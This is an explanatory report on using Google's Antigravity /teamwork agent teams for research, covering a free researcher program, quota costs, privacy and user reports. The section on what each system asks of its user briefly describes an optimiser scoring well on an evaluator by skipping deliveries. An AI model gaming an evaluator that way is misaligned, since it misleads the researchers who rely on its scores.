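Google announced its offer to researchers three days before the /teamwork launch. EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026) reports that scientists could apply for six months of free use of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon through Antigravity's highest tier, and that Google would select applicants based on eligibility and capacity. KIberblick reports that the program is for 10,000 university researchers.

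If the highest tier means the $200 plan, each place is worth about $1,200 and the whole scheme about $12 million at list prices. A free place presumably has the same quota as a paid one, so a large job might still require paid credits. Google also removed Argon from Antigravity's menu on 1 December, so later participants get only one of the two models originally offered.

Google had made a smaller offer in October. Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026) describes a separate scheme that also includes scientific tools such as AlphaFold 3.

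The November launch also included Deep Review, which Google Research says gives detailed AI feedback on complex documents. Users get two free runs a week. A mathematician could use one to check a draft proof for gaps.

### How far a monthly plan goes

Agentpedia's *Pricing Guide* (2026), which is independent and was checked against Google's documentation on 30 October, lists two paid tiers, Pro and Ultra. Ultra came in two sizes, which allowed five or 20 times as much usage in Antigravity as Pro. Quotas on both tiers refilled every five hours until the subscriber reached a weekly limit. After that, the subscriber could wait for the next week, switch models, upgrade or spend credits. Credits are prepaid, and Google deducts them at the price developers pay for the same model.

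Google does not state these quotas in tokens. When it raised the limits in December 2025, it said only that usage depends on the "work done" by the agent, so complex reasoning uses more of the quota than a simple task (Google, 2025).

For the preview in May, Google warned that a team might use up a week's quota on the $200 plan midway through its first task, and recommended buying extra credits. If a team stopped, the user could buy more credits and tell it to continue from the same point.

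Based on that warning, the $200 plan would cover roughly two jobs a month that each use as many tokens as the operating-system build. This assumes that a week's quota covers half of one job and that the subscriber uses Antigravity for nothing else. The same job would take much longer on the other plans if their weekly limits follow the advertised ratios.

| Plan | US price per month, October 2026 | Usage compared with Pro | Weeks of quota for one job |
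|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $19.99 | 1 | 40 |
| Ultra, smaller size | $99.99 | 5 | 8 |
| Ultra, larger size | $199.99 | 20 | 2 |

On these assumptions, the June expansion allowed Pro subscribers to start a job of this size, but they would need about nine months of quota to finish it.

Someone on the $200 plan could instead buy credits for the second half. The whole build would have cost $917 at May's prices, so half would cost about $458, more than twice the monthly fee.

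A newer model would probably cost more. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Neon是好车，奈何Antigravity跑不起来* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives prices for Gemini 4 Neon, the mid-priced model that Google released in November. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens and $0.15 per million tokens reread from a cache. If it needed the same 2.6 billion tokens and 1% of them were output, the job would cost about $1,740. Carbon is more expensive still, as its introductory prices were due to double after 30 November to $4 for input and $20 for output, according to EconoTimes.

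The quota is the least certain part of this estimate. TaxHeal's *Google has tripled Gemini usage limits for Antigravity, twice* (2026) reported on 25 May that Google had raised the limits ninefold within 48 hours. TaxHeal is an obscure source, but if the increase applied to weekly limits and lasted, the $200 plan would cover four or five of these jobs a week.

Ultra subscribers later reported, however, that their quotas were about 40% lower after a reset on 1 December, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*, published on 4 December. Under the original assumptions, a cut of that size would lengthen the job from two weeks to more than three. TechRadar also reported that the five-hour limits had been removed, so a team could work longer without a pause but might use up a week's quota in a single run. TecStudio's *Google Antigravity chega a 5 milhões de usuários semanais* (2026) reported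 on 5 December that Google had reset everyone's quota again that week without announcing a permanent change to the limits.

### Where the work runs

In May, the /teamwork preview ran on the subscriber's own computer, which had to stay awake for the whole job. If it went to sleep during a three-day run, that would interrupt the team.

Google has since moved other Antigravity features to the cloud. TecStudio describes additions such as /swarm and scheduled tasks that continue while the user's computer is off. It does not list /teamwork among them, so /teamwork users may still need to leave a computer running.

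Running agents locally does not keep the work private. According to *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026), commands run on the user's computer, but Antigravity sends prompts and relevant code to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the user picks a Claude model. A hospital laboratory would have to consider this before letting agents read patient records. Agents in a /teamwork run follow the permissions the user has set for the project.

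### What each system asks of its user

AlphaEvolve requires the most skill before the search starts. Writing an evaluator takes some programming, and the logistics researcher would have to anticipate loopholes, such as a planner scoring well by skipping deliveries.

AI co-scientist is much easier to start, since its user only has to state a research goal. Deciding which suggestions deserve a laboratory test is harder. A beginner could write as good a question as the specialists in the leukaemia study but would struggle to choose among the suggested drugs.

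/teamwork users need to specify a project well and judge the result. The physics group can let the agents write the tests, but someone has to notice what those tests leave out. The group also has to decide whether a faster simulation is still good enough for research. Programmers are used to this work because they often write specifications and review other people's code. A biologist who has done neither may find it harder than writing a research goal.

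Antigravity's default settings may not help scientists with that review. Copes reports that new users who choose "Science" when the app asks what kind of work they do get a layout that hides the terminal and the line-by-line code changes. The physicists would need to switch to the software engineering layout to see exactly what the agents had changed. The agents work the same way in both layouts.

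In May, Google advised preview users to choose Gemini 3.5 Flash because other models would produce "a particularly hefty bill".

### What outside users report

Antigravity had five million weekly users by 5 December 2026, but detailed independent accounts of using /teamwork on research problems seem to be rare. Most published accounts describe Antigravity in general. The clearest praise for large teams of agents comes from Mohan, who leads Antigravity and gave it while announcing wider access to /teamwork.

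虎嗅网 collected mixed reports in November. Users liked Neon's speed and the look of the interfaces it built. In a test of building an email system, Antigravity produced the most features but did not connect to the real Gmail, and it crashed twice. When reviewing code, it raised false alarms 5.2% of the time, less often than the rival tools Claude Code and Codex. But it found fewer real defects than either, with a weighted detection rate of 70.7%. /teamwork relies on agents to review code where no better check exists, so defects could go unnoticed if those agents have a similar weakness.

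Other users complained of slow responses, frozen tasks and hours spent on simple edits without progress. Some said Antigravity lost track of the start of a conversation after about 128,000 tokens.

An earlier complaint, in the forum thread *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, involved scientific work. A user had asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to check a proposed AI design against three long technical documents. According to Claude Opus 4.6's analysis of the log, the agent read files 160 times but wrote to them only twice, because it kept running out of context, losing the details and starting to read again. The user was not running /teamwork, whose handover files and separate agents are meant to prevent this. The thread is still a good reason to check on a long job before it uses up a week's quota.

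Quotas are another frequent complaint. A subscriber wrote in *Tokenomics for Ultra* that the limits had cut full days of work to about four productive hours, while a Claude subscription allowed up to 18 hours a day. This is one person's workload, but it fits the later complaints in TechRadar.

TechRadar also mentions developers whose accounts Google had suspended by mistake. For a scientist who keeps email and research files with Google, losing the whole account would be far worse than losing Antigravity. But 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news service, reported on 2 December that under Google's revised terms, a suspension from Antigravity no longer affects services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

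### Whether outsiders get what Google's researchers had

Outside users can use many of the same models as Google's researchers, but sometimes only briefly. On 15 October, *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* (Schoon, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers were getting Argon, the model behind the Zircon and libgav1 translations. *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates its removal to 1 December, less than seven weeks later. The Rewrite pattern was still unreleased in mid-November, so outside users may never have had Argon and Rewrite together in Antigravity.

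They probably have not lost much capability. Ultra subscribers can use Carbon, which is stronger than Argon, and both Pro and Ultra include Neon. 虎嗅网 reports that when Neon came out, it scored slightly higher than Carbon on a general test of ability by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. However, an outside group that tried and failed to repeat the Zircon translation could not tell whether the different model caused the failure.

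Users of the older systems may also get a different setup from the one Google used. In May, Google DeepMind was testing AI co-scientist with AlphaFold only in selected research collaborations, so users of Hypothesis Generation may not get that combination. Argon has been the default model for AlphaEvolve cloud customers' new experiments since 26 October, whereas Google's engineers obtained the system's best-known results with much older models.

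Google's researchers also worked with human experts, some of whom presumably knew the framework well, and no subscription includes that help. Google has not published how many hours the experts spent, how many attempts failed or what the two code translations cost, so a university group that wants to translate a 50,000-line program can't tell from Google's results whether to budget hundreds of dollars or tens of thousands.
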